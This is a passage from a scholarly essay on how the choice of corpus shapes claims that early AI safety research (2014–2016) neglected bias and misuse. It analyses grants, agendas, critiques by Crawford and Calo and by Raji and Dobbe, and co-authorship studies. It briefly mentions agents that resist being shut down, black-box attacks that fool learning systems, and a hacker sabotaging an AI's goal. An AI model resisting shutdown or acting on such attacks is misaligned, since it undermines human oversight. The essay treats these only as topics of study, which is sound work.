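| Ethics of research and development | 2 | A code of ethics for AI researchers; workshops on responsible innovation |
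| Law | 1 | Liability for harm done by autonomous systems |
| Weapons | 1 | What "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires |
| Education | 2 | Training in reasoning for AI students |

Seven grants therefore went to work on law, ethics, economics and weapons, and 23 went to technical work, if machine ethics counts as technical. David Parkes's grant could arguably count as an eighth, because he proposed using economic theory to design the rules under which many AI systems interact, but the table lists it as technical.

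The seven grants were more than token, but some were small. Heather Roff received $136,918 for *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, and Peter Asaro received $116,974 for *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Together with the funding for the meeting on work and the workshops on innovation, these two grants came to about $503,000, a third of the $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre.

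None of the 37 summaries is about discrimination. Benjamin Rubinstein mentioned credit risk as a use of machine learning, but he was worried about people manipulating such systems, not about the systems treating people unfairly. Vincent Conitzer hoped his program would correct human bias, like the machine in Moor's disaster example. People would compare their moral judgements with the program's and notice their own mistakes, such as partiality.

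The absence of grants for work on discrimination is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. The institute wanted to complement ordinary funding and told applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for National Science Foundation funding, so fairness researchers might reasonably have applied elsewhere. Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants were unsure what was eligible, and it could not publish the rejected proposals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers rejected work on discrimination or never received any.

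A critic who selects works by funder will include research on weapons, unemployment, liability and financial crashes. Nearly all of this is excluded if the critic counts only work by MIRI employees, even though MIRI's Fallenstein was one of the 37 grant holders.

### A stated definition

Under the third rule, a work counts if its subject fits a stated definition, no matter who wrote it. The rule can therefore include works by strangers who happened to study the same problem.

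Which works count depends largely on the definition. Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident excludes a paper on deliberate attacks against learning systems but arguably includes one on unintended discrimination. The test that the Future of Life Institute set for its 2015 grants includes both, because one tries to make AI more robust and the other tries to make it more beneficial. The institute ruled out only the standard goal of making AI more capable, so most AI ethics research would count as AI safety under its test.

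A critic may also read a definition more broadly than it was meant. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents to set the subject of their paper, and they listed privacy, fairness and abuse under a heading that called those problems "in Safety" too. Treating their definition of an accident as their definition of safety makes their view seem narrower than it was.

### Citation by the agendas

A critic can also count only the works that the agendas cite. This keeps the critic's taste out of the selection, and a citation is some evidence that the writers knew of the work.

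However, people cite works for many reasons. The references in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" include a 1923 paper on agricultural experiments, several papers on econometrics, and a recording of the video game *Super Mario World* in which the player gets the console to run arbitrary code. Nobody would call these early AI safety thought. The critic has to exclude them individually, which requires the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid.

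The omissions are stranger. Amodei and colleagues did not cite MIRI's 2014 agenda, though they cited a later paper on decision theory by the same two people. They also did not cite "Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, although they discussed agents that resist being shut down and cited two other papers on the problem. Starting from MIRI's reference list instead would include "Corrigibility", which is one of the papers supporting that agenda. So this rule also requires choosing which agenda to start from.

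It also excludes any work that appeared too late to cite, which matters because fairness research was changing fast in 2016.

### Severity of the harm

Some people would reserve the term "safety" for the worst outcomes. They can argue that money and researchers are scarce, so a field that covers every harm will neglect the largest ones. Applying this rule means setting a threshold of severity and including only works on harms that could exceed it.

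The threshold for counting a work can be very high. In its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), the Future of Life Institute gave examples of research that does not automatically count as AI existential safety research. These included making sure that "recidivism prediction systems do not discriminate based on race", which was the subject of ProPublica's study of COMPAS. On a page about its fellowships, the institute called such work valuable but outside their scope.

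In 2015, Steinhardt used a lower threshold than a threat to human existence, namely harm to a large fraction of the earth's population. A spike in unemployment could meet this threshold without threatening human existence, so the choice of threshold changes which works count.

The deeper problem is that severity is a property of harms, and one piece of research may help with both minor and severe ones. A speech recogniser that detects when its output is uncertain would help a caller with an accent. The same technique might stop an industrial control system from acting on a confident mistake. The institute allowed for this by adding that the excluded work does count if researchers do it as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. But then two teams could write the same paper on racial bias, and only one paper would count because only one team had such a plan.

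The institute's standard had changed considerably since its earlier grants. In 2015 it funded André Platzer's methods for verifying AI in cars, aircraft and robots, which built on his safety analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its later definition lists preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles as work that does not automatically count.

### A definition in use today

The last rule is to use a current official definition of "AI safety." This is practical because readers today will probably understand the term in its current sense, but official bodies do not agree on a definition.

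The broadest international attempt is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 experts. It deals with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives three categories of risk:

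- *Malicious use* covers crime, manipulation, cyber-attacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- *Malfunctions* include unreliable behaviour and possible loss of control.
- *Systemic risks* include effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

This scope includes misuse, economic harm and some harms to individuals, as well as accidents. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. But a score like COMPAS falls outside the scope because it does only one task, however serious the discrimination.

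Developers of the most capable models define AI safety more narrowly, and their definitions have changed. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but dropped persuasion, which the company had tracked since 2023. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the institute published the 2026 report, which is the leading official survey of AI safety, even though its own name no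 longer includes "safety".

Applying any of these scopes to work from 2014–2016 is anachronistic. Nobody then had a general-purpose model of the kind Bengio and colleagues discuss, so a strict reader would have to exclude Amodei and colleagues' office robot as well as COMPAS. The result would also depend on when the critic judged the work. A critic who used the British institute's remit as the standard could have reached different verdicts on the same work in January and March 2025.

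Using a current definition of AI safety is also circular, because today's boundaries partly result from how the communities divided after 2016. If a current definition excludes fairness research, the reason may be that safety researchers left it to others, which is what the critic wants to examine. A current definition is still useful for finding early work that bears on today's problems, but it is a poor guide to what people in 2014 could have been expected to cover.

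### Ten works under the six rules

The ten works compared below include a 2016 paper on "practical black-box attacks", in which Papernot and colleagues showed how to fool a deep learning system without seeing its inner workings. They also include the machine ethics paper that the Andersons presented at the AAAI workshop in January 2015.

The verdicts depend on exact tests, which are these:

- *Label*: the title contains "AI safety".
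- *Membership*: an author worked at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, or led one of the 2015 grants.
- *Definition*: the harm is an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense.
- *Citation*: Amodei and colleagues cite the work.
- *Severity*: the harm could reach Steinhardt's threshold.
- *Today*: the subject falls within the scope of the 2026 international report, read literally.

"Partly" means that some of the work passes, or that it passes on one reasonable reading.

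| Work | Label | Membership | Definition | Citation | Severity | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | no | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | yes | yes | yes | (source) | partly | partly |
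| "Corrigibility", 2015 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hardt and colleagues, 2016 | no | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2015 | no | no | partly | yes | no | no |
| Abadi and colleagues, 2016 | no | no | partly | yes | no | no |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | no | no | no | yes | unclear | no |
| Anderson and Anderson, 2015 | no | venue only | partly | no | no | no |

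The label column is nearly useless, since it leaves out even *Superintelligence*. Searching full texts instead of titles would find more works, including some that mention AI safety only to distinguish it from their own subject.

Counting the works cited in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" produces the oddest corpus. It includes papers on discrimination, privacy and attacks, but excludes the first of the four agendas. It also separates two fairness papers that get the same verdict in every other column, only because of when they were published. Adebayo and colleagues wrote about discrimination in predictive modelling in 2015, and "Concrete Problems" cites them twice. Hardt and colleagues published their paper on equality of opportunity in October 2016, four months after "Concrete Problems" came out.

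Three fairness and privacy papers received a verdict of "partly" because it is disputed whether the definition of an accident covers the problems they study. Unequal errors and leaked training data count as accidents only in some circumstances.

The paper by Papernot and colleagues fails the definition more clearly, because it studies an adversary who means to cause the error. The severity of such attacks depends on the target, since seizing the fleets of cars that Steinhardt imagined would be far more serious than fooling one face recognition system. The paper also doesn't count under the membership column, because of who wrote it. But the Future of Life Institute paid Rubinstein to study the same general problem, so a critic who judges by the topics funders supported, rather than the people, would have reason to include it.

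The Andersons' paper appeared in the same workshop volume as "Corrigibility", so it counts under a rule that includes the whole workshop, but not under one based on employers or grants.

The agenda by Russell and colleagues gets three "partly" verdicts because it is so broad. It covers accidents, jobs, law and weapons, only some of which would pass a test of severity. The paper by Amodei and colleagues loses marks in the last two columns because it covers problems in ordinary machine learning systems that they expected to matter more as AI advanced. Neither a severity threshold nor a scope limited to general-purpose models handles such work well.

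### Broad and narrow uses of the term

Raji and Dobbe want a wider framing of "AI safety". Silva and Oduro define the term narrowly, but they do so to criticise researchers who work within that definition, so the writers who argue about the term don't divide neatly into a broad camp and a narrow one. The Future of Life Institute avoided the dispute by defining "AI *existential* safety", which leaves others free to use "AI safety" more broadly.

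Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, uses both terms fairly narrowly. He writes that, roughly speaking, AI ethics deals with the more incremental effects of present-day AI, while AI safety puts more emphasis on the transformative consequences of future AI, including existential risk. He grants that the terms are fuzzy and overlap. He thinks the perceived conflict centres on a supposed competition for a fixed pool of attention and resources, and rests mostly on misunderstandings. He would prefer both sides to join forces against "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster.

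His distinction describes the two fields' emphases reasonably well, but it would make a poor inclusion rule. Scams and faked sexual images are present-day harms, yet the 2026 report treats them as safety issues. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would fall on both sides, because it proposed experiments on existing systems with future ones in mind.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, reject the division between AI ethics and AI safety. They write that the tension became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems. Some researchers who worked on existing harms replied that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues collected stereotypes of the two communities from the press, blogs and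 social media, and argue that these stereotypes miss the overlap and goodwill between the communities. They also cite empirical evidence that opinions about AI are too varied to fit two camps.

They also suggest ways to reduce the conflict. For example, an institution can give different concerns to different teams, and people can say publicly when they agree with the "other side". They recommend testing contested claims empirically where possible. The claim that the early agendas ignored a given harm can be tested this way once the critic has stated an inclusion rule.

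If Bristow and colleagues are right, a person's membership in one community is a weak guide to their views, because they can share many of the other community's concerns. Their evidence is about the 2020s, when both communities were much larger, but the mixture of subjects in the 2015 grants suggests that the boundary was already loose. One grant funded Wendell Wallach's workshops to bring together people working on the design of safe and controllable AI in different disciplines. He explained in his proposal that they were often unaware of work in neighbouring fields and so missed gaps in their own research.

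## How the choice of works produces or removes a blind spot

Wallach thought that researchers missed gaps in their own work because they did not know what people in neighbouring fields were doing. Critics can misjudge a field in the same way if they leave neighbouring fields out of the works they review.

### Coverage of a topic

The *coverage* of a topic is the fraction of works in a corpus that discuss it.

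The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the existential-risk community produced 40 works, including 2 on bias and 30 on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a system. Suppose fairness researchers produced 20 works, all on bias and none on loss of control.

| Corpus (invented) | Works | Coverage of bias | Coverage of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk community | 40 | 2 of 40, or 5% | 30 of 40, or 75% |
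| Fairness research | 20 | 20 of 20, or 100% | 0 of 20, or 0% |
| Both together | 60 | 22 of 60, or 37% | 30 of 60, or 50% |

Coverage of bias is 5% in the community's 40 works and 37% in all 60. A critic who reads only the 40 therefore concludes that early AI safety thought neglected bias, while a defender who reads all 60 sees no neglect. Both counts are correct, so the two disagree only about which works to include.

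Conversely, someone who read only the fairness works could complain that early research on the harms of AI completely ignored loss of control. Adding the other 40 works removes that gap too, because half of the combined corpus is about loss of control.

Coverage in a combined corpus is an average of the coverage in its parts, weighted by their size:

(40/60 × 5%) + (20/60 × 100%) = 37%

The share of works about bias in the combined set therefore always lies between the shares in its parts, and where it lies depends on how many works are added. With 36 fairness works instead of 20, bias would account for 38 of 76 works, or half. If a broad rule counts fairness research as early AI safety thought, a fairness workshop that accepted more papers would make early AI safety thought appear more attentive to bias.

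The measure is crude. It gives a short workshop paper the same weight as Bostrom's book, and it depends on what counts as treating a topic. On a lenient test, a single line is enough, so one of the four agendas (25%) treats bias because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a line on fairness. On a strict test, a work must recommend research on the topic, and none of the four does so for bias. With Steinhardt's essay as a fifth work, coverage of misuse is 80% on the lenient test and 40% on the strict one.

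Low coverage of a subject shows at most an omission, not a blind spot, because no fixed level of coverage counts as enough. Five per cent may be too little for a field that claims to study every harm from AI, but plenty for a field with twenty other subjects.

### Findings that are true by construction

A finding is *true by construction* if it follows from how someone defined the corpus or its categories, whatever the works contain. Suppose the critic now removes the two works on bias from the community's 40, arguing that they belong to AI ethics. Coverage falls to 0 of 38. It would be zero even if the community had written 200 papers on bias, because the critic would have removed them all. A good check is to ask whether any work someone might have written could have changed the result.

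A definition can have the same effect less visibly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, describes AI safety as a field focused on the long-term risks of creating artificial general intelligence. This definition would exclude a paper on racial bias in a lending program, so a corpus built with it would contain almost nothing on bias. The guide doesn't keep to the definition, since it calls "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" a landmark and presents that paper's five problems as applying to current as well as future AI.

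Defenders can make the opposite mistake. If they add the 20 fairness works *because* those works are about bias, that choice alone guarantees that coverage will rise. A fairer broad rule would admit, for example, every paper on harms from AI at a given set of conferences. Papers on bias would then enter along with papers on other harms, and coverage could rise or fall.

The 5% figure is accurate for the existential-risk community's 40 works. But using it to conclude that early AI safety thought neglected bias is circular, because this assumes that those works are all of early AI safety thought, which is the point in dispute. A reader who would include the fairness workshops has no reason to accept that conclusion. The assumption is easy to overlook because the community itself adopted the name "AI safety", as the Future of Life Institute did when it relabelled its grants.

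A finding of a blind spot is not circular if the critic chooses the community's members without regard to their topics and limits the claim to that community. For example, the rules of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme allowed projects on discrimination, so the lack of one among the 37 winners is evidence about the programme.

A selection rule can be only partly independent of topic. MIRI hired people to work on aligning advanced systems, so a list of its staff's papers is partly a selection by topic, even though the rule selects only by employer. But members of the community could still write about bias, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did in their mortgage example. A critic can also check the result by repeating the count with funders or venues in place of employers. Silva and Oduro took a similar precaution in their count of recent papers. They admitted that one result was partly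 true by construction and added measures that did not depend on their own labels.

### Gaps that a broad corpus hides

Of the 22 works on bias, 20 came from people whom the existential-risk community may never have read, so the figure of 37% for the combined corpus is less reassuring than it looks. This matters for problems that require knowledge of both discrimination and the control of capable systems, such as a machine that learns human values by watching managers reject women.

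Suppose none of the 60 invented works discusses bias and loss of control together. The narrow and broad corpora then both have zero coverage of the joint problem. Adding works on bias alone, or on loss of control alone, increases coverage of that topic but leaves coverage of the joint problem at zero.

Silva and Oduro identified 6,408 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 2020 to 2025, and 254 of them, or 4%, focused on race. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 8, or less than 0.4%, even mentioned race in the abstract. The combined figure doesn't show how much the two fields differed, so coverage should be reported for each part of a corpus as well as for the whole.

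### Crawford and Calo's charge against AI research

Crawford and Calo aimed their 2016 complaint about the lack of agreed methods at AI research in general, not at the existential-risk community. Their main evidence came from that year's four White House workshops, which they had helped to organise and which included dozens of presentations. The article's ten references include two works from the existential-risk community, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which was published four months before the article.

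Crawford and Calo sorted the existing responses to AI's social effects into three types:

- *Deploy and comply.* A company follows the law and industry practice, and repairs its product when people object. In 2015, for instance, Google changed its image recognition program after it had labelled a black couple as gorillas. Crawford and Calo also put here Google's proposed "red button" for stopping a system that seems to be getting out of control, for which they cite Armstrong and Orseau.
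- *Values in design.* Designers find out what the likely users care about, such as privacy, and build the product accordingly. These methods often take for granted that someone will build the system.
- *Thought experiments.* People imagine a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity, or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. The car example offers little help in deciding how safe such cars should be before they go on the road, or whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

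Crawford and Calo thought all three approaches were valuable but not enough, even together. They proposed a fourth, "social-systems analysis", which would consider a system's possible effects on everyone at every stage, from conception to regulation. In Chicago, for example, the police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted analysts to examine the history behind the police data, consult the community, and ask whether the police used similar techniques to identify officers likely to engage in misconduct.

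Their other main example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended that doctors send home patients with asthma, which puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing further care.

This is an accident by Amodei and colleagues' definition, because the designers wanted to find the patients in danger and misleading training data produced a harmful and unexpected result. So one of Crawford and Calo's examples falls within the scope of a safety agenda they did not cite. But Crawford and Calo also wanted to examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the data, and Amodei and colleagues proposed nothing similar.

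Changing which works are included does little to weaken Crawford and Calo's criticism, because they complained about a lack of agreement, and including more works doesn't show that researchers agreed. They had already taken the FAT/ML workshops into account. Adding the fairness papers of autumn 2016 strengthens their case. Chouldechova, like Kleinberg and colleagues, had just proved that several reasonable measures of fairness conflict, so researchers could not agree on how to assess even a single risk score.

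For the 2016 FAT/ML workshop, Crawford, Barocas, Hanna Wallach and two others wrote a paper about the ethics of AI systems that carry out experiments. If the workshop's papers count as early AI safety thought, then Crawford, one of the people who alleged the blind spot, also contributed to that thought.

The charge of a blind spot is still defensible for AI research as a whole. It is poor evidence that MIRI or related groups had one, because Crawford and Calo cited only two works from that community and examined neither in detail.

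The article also opens with a causal claim, that fears about future AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". No choice of corpus could settle this, because it depends on whether researchers would have studied deployed systems if they had not been worrying about superintelligence. Crawford and Calo offer no evidence that they would have. They do write that hypothetical scenarios had dominated *public debate*, but that doesn't show how researchers spent their time.

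The limited evidence from the period suggests that work on risks from advanced AI drew few researchers away from the study of courts and hospitals. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that fairly few people at organisations working on these risks had substantial experience of mainstream AI research. He also thought that mainstream researchers had little incentive to take up the subject. A year earlier, an Open Philanthropy overview with the same main title had put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Institutes that small could hardly have attracted many people from other research, though Bostrom's book may well have drawn journalists.

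### Raji and Dobbe's charge against "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Raji and Dobbe examined one research agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They took three of its five problems, leaving out reward hacking and distributional shift, and looked for real cases that fitted each description. They objected to the paper's vocabulary because they thought an engineer who used it would recognise the type of failure but misunderstand the cause.

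For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes. A Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in Florida in May 2016, and an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018. Press reports concentrated on what the software had failed to recognise. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, focused on how people had operated and supervised the cars. Uber's operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and the board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver also failed to use an available safeguard, relying too much on the autopilot when he could have overridden it.

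For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years, hoping it would advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law kept Watson's developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe concluded that machine learning doesn't suit some tasks, a possibility that an engineer looking for oversight that takes less human effort might not consider.

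Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a class action over the exposure of subscribers' private records. They doubted that Netflix would have compromised if American law had protected video records less strongly. In their view, people who control a system may know that it harms others and go ahead anyway, so a theory of side effects should not assume that designers mean well.

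Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding "negative externalities", costs that fall on others. They wanted an agent that understood the interests of the people and other agents around it and did not harm them. So they had considered harm to third parties, but not a designer who profits from it. The Netflix case also concerns privacy, which they list separately as a related problem. Part of the failure that Raji and Dobbe found comes from their own decision to treat the case as a side effect.

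Raji and Dobbe's criticism of the paper by Amodei and colleagues does not depend on which other works are included, because no other work can change what that paper says. Their cases can show that the vocabulary sometimes misleads people, but not how often, because they chose cases to fit the three problems rather than drawing a sample. They called the study an initial investigation.

Hindsight is a further difficulty, because Amodei and colleagues could not have known about the Uber crash or either of the board's findings. But they could have known that people rely too much on automation, since Raji and Dobbe describe this as a well-studied problem and cite research on it from 1997.

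Raji and Dobbe's conclusion is broader than their test. They write that "AI safety" too often focuses on the developer's control over the system. If "AI safety" means all work on how AI might harm people, the fairness literature contains counterexamples. Dwork and colleagues designed their method on the assumption that the vendor might not be trustworthy, and Raji and Dobbe themselves cite Crawford's FAT/ML paper for the point that releasing an untested system is an ethical dilemma. If the term means only the existential-risk community, Russell and colleagues are a partial exception, because they raised questions of liability, law and public policy.

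Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made a similar charge against an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Two documents published almost nine years apart are some evidence of a lasting habit, but supporting the broad conclusion would require examining more.

Raji and Dobbe point to harms that people suffer before a system makes any decision, such as low pay for the workers who label its training data, the collection of millions of faces without consent, and the effect of large computations on the climate. The definition of an accident does not cover these harms because none of them is a misbehaviour of the finished system. Most of the sources that Raji and Dobbe cite for them date from 2019 or later, so the fairness research of 2016 may have missed them too. If it did, adding that research to the corpus would not remove the blind spot.

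### Division of labour

Defenders of the agendas can accept the critic's finding that the safety community paid little attention to bias but deny that this was a fault. They can argue that fairness researchers were working on discrimination, so safety researchers could work on something else.

Neither Soares and Fallenstein nor Amodei and colleagues gave this reason for leaving out fairness. Karnofsky came closer when he explained Open Philanthropy's priorities. He distinguished misuse and accidents from other risks of widespread AI use, such as automation that increases inequality. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on these other risks because he expected them to develop gradually, to be less extreme and to be "somewhat less neglected".

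Karnofsky's example was employment, so applying his reasons to discrimination is an inference. Steinhardt had already made the point about severity. The point about gradual change depends on somebody noticing the harm in time. Broward County, Florida, had been using COMPAS scores since at least 2013, and ProPublica published its analysis in the same month as Karnofsky's post. On neglect, Karnofsky gave no count of the people working on each problem, although one was possible.

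The strongest evidence for the reply that the two fields had divided the labour is that fairness research had its own workshops, and that Amodei and colleagues knew enough about it to cite six works. The reply is weaker on whether each side used the other's results, as it should under a division of labour. Amodei and colleagues expected "fruitful intersection" between the related problems and their own, but did not describe any.

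Critics can reply that naming a problem is not the same as working on it. Silva and Oduro make this point about race, warning that a paper may name anti-Blackness without addressing it adequately. A researcher who writes that fairness is urgent and then studies something else has contributed nothing to fairness research. If every safety paper contained such a sentence, coverage on the lenient test would reach 100% without anyone being better protected.

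This is true but incomplete. Every division of labour requires people to leave some problems to others, and few people blame fairness researchers for not working on loss of control. It matters more whether the two sides had divided the work between them or one had gone its own way. Hardt and Barocas took their questions from a White House review, not from any arrangement with safety researchers. The existential-risk community had grants to give in 2015 and gave none for work on discrimination.

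The number of works on bias in each community doesn't show whether the two had an arrangement to divide up topics or were indifferent to each other's work, because either would lead to few such works in one community and many in the other. Grants and citations are more useful evidence, and they suggest something in between, since "Concrete Problems" approves of fairness research but makes little use of it.

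### Misuse as a control

Bias had its own research community, so adding that community's papers can always fill a gap in the coverage of bias. Misuse is a useful comparison because neither the existential-risk community nor the fairness researchers made it their main subject. A combined corpus cannot cover a topic at a higher rate than the part that covers it most. If both communities wrote little about misuse, combining their papers does not fill that gap.

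People inside the existential-risk community noticed this at the time. In its 2015 overview, Open Philanthropy warned that governments or others might use advanced AI as a weapon or a tool of social control. It judged such risks potentially as important as loss of control, but reported that they had not been a major focus for MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI might be that a country could use it to improve or even automate its military strategy, which might unsettle nuclear deterrence. Yet the agenda he co-wrote a year later has only one reference on abuse.

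Karnofsky wanted more work on misuse too. He hoped that institutions with policy expertise would study how governments, companies and researchers should respond, perhaps starting with the surveillance technology and drones of the time. But in a later page on the same subject, Open Philanthropy said it would fund technical research on accidents and leave the rest to work on strategy and policy.

Yampolskiy wrote about misuse at greater length in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). The paper describes eight ways an AI system could become dangerous, classified by cause (a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system itself) and by timing (before or after deployment). Deliberate acts before deployment include sabotage by someone with access to the code and the building of robot soldiers and cyber weapons. After deployment, a hacker might change a plus sign to a minus, so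 that a system built to cure cancer tries to cause as many cases as possible.

He observed that most AI safety work dealt with poor design, and argued that deliberate malice was the most important problem in the field, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault on purpose. He admitted that it would be hard to distinguish an evil AI from a more effective weapon. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many lists of AI risks, used his scheme as the starting point for its own classification by cause. By then, 116 works had cited his scheme.

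Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote in *Unethical Research* that researchers had published hundreds of papers on making machines safe but, as far as they knew, none on how someone might design a malevolent one. This is a narrower claim than saying nobody had studied misuse. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) lists their paper among the presentations at a July 2016 ethics workshop partly funded by the Future of Life Institute. The institute and Elon Musk had also partly funded Yampolskiy's taxonomy. His papers therefore belong to the existential-risk community if works are sorted by funder, but not if they are sorted by employer, because he worked at the University of Louisville.

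Much more work existed outside that community. Yampolskiy mentioned the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a group of organisations that sought to ban weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval. Computer security researchers had studied attacks on software for decades, though most of those attacks did not involve AI.

The most thorough judgement on this work came soon afterwards in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which reported on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford about malicious uses of AI and on the participants' further research. Its 26 authors came from both sides of the boundary. Some worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI or Open Philanthropy, and others at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, or the security company Endgame. They included Amodei, Steinhardt, Yampolskiy and Heather Roff,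 who had received one of the 2015 grants for her work on weapons.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cited relevant research on cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons, automated social media accounts and terrorism. It also cited a congressional hearing, a workshop organised by the White House and a Department of Homeland Security report that had raised the subject. But it said that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. This gap mattered because the same method could serve several kinds of attacker. A program that recognises faces could guide a weapon, and one that imitates a voice could help a thief or spread propaganda, so specialists in drones or in computer security would each see only part of the problem.

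Brundage and colleagues also wrote that work on the social effects of AI had paid more attention to unintentional harms, such as algorithmic bias, than to deliberate attacks. They cited Crawford and Calo's article as part of that work. In this set of works, bias was the better-covered topic, which is the reverse of what critics usually say about the safety agendas. However, Brundage and colleagues did not publish a count, and people who write a report on a subject have some reason to present it as neglected.

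They described AI safety as the effort to make systems do what their designers and users intend without causing unintended harm. Someone who commits a crime with AI intends the harm, so this definition excludes misuse, and using it to prove that AI safety overlooked misuse would be circular. Yet they cited all four agendas as examples of AI safety, including the one by Russell and colleagues, who had asked for research on autonomous weapons and cyber-attacks. The claim that nobody had studied misuse as a whole does not depend on the definition.

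| Claim about misuse | Existential-risk community's works | All the literatures together |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody discussed it | False, since Russell and colleagues and Steinhardt did | False |
| It was a minor subject | True of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, according to Open Philanthropy | False for autonomous weapons, which had a literature and a campaign |
| Nobody had analysed it comprehensively | True, according to Brundage and colleagues | True, according to Brundage and colleagues |

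When the critic adds specialists from outside, the gap in the middle row closes, as it does for bias in the invented example, but the gap in the last row remains. Yampolskiy's taxonomy comes closest to an exception, but only two of its eight pathways concern deliberate acts, and it lists dangers without analysing how attackers and defenders would respond to one another. A single comprehensive study from before 2018 would refute the claim. If there was none, the gap in the last row existed in 2014–2016 under every inclusion rule, so the boundary around AI safety did not create it.

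## What studies of publications and co-authorship have measured

Brundage and colleagues judged that researchers had neglected malicious uses of AI, but published no count of papers. Later researchers have counted papers, and some have traced co-authorship. Most of their data date from 2018 or later, when AI safety and AI ethics were both much larger fields than in 2014–2016.

### Who writes with whom

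Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published by twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They selected papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to keep only those whose main contribution, based on the title and abstract, was to one of the two fields. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

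The second step was necessary because the keywords alone had high false positive rates, 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, in a test on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand. The language model did better. Of 120 of its decisions, one human annotator agreed with 109 and another with 113.

Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its keyword matches came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and as mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author by combining the matches from all of that person's papers. Leaving out anyone with a single paper reduced the network to 4,564 people, 51% of them mixed.

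*Homophily* is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it is the share of co-author links that stay within a field:

H = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within a field, joining either two safety authors or two ethics authors. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, only about 51 of every 100 links would be within a field.

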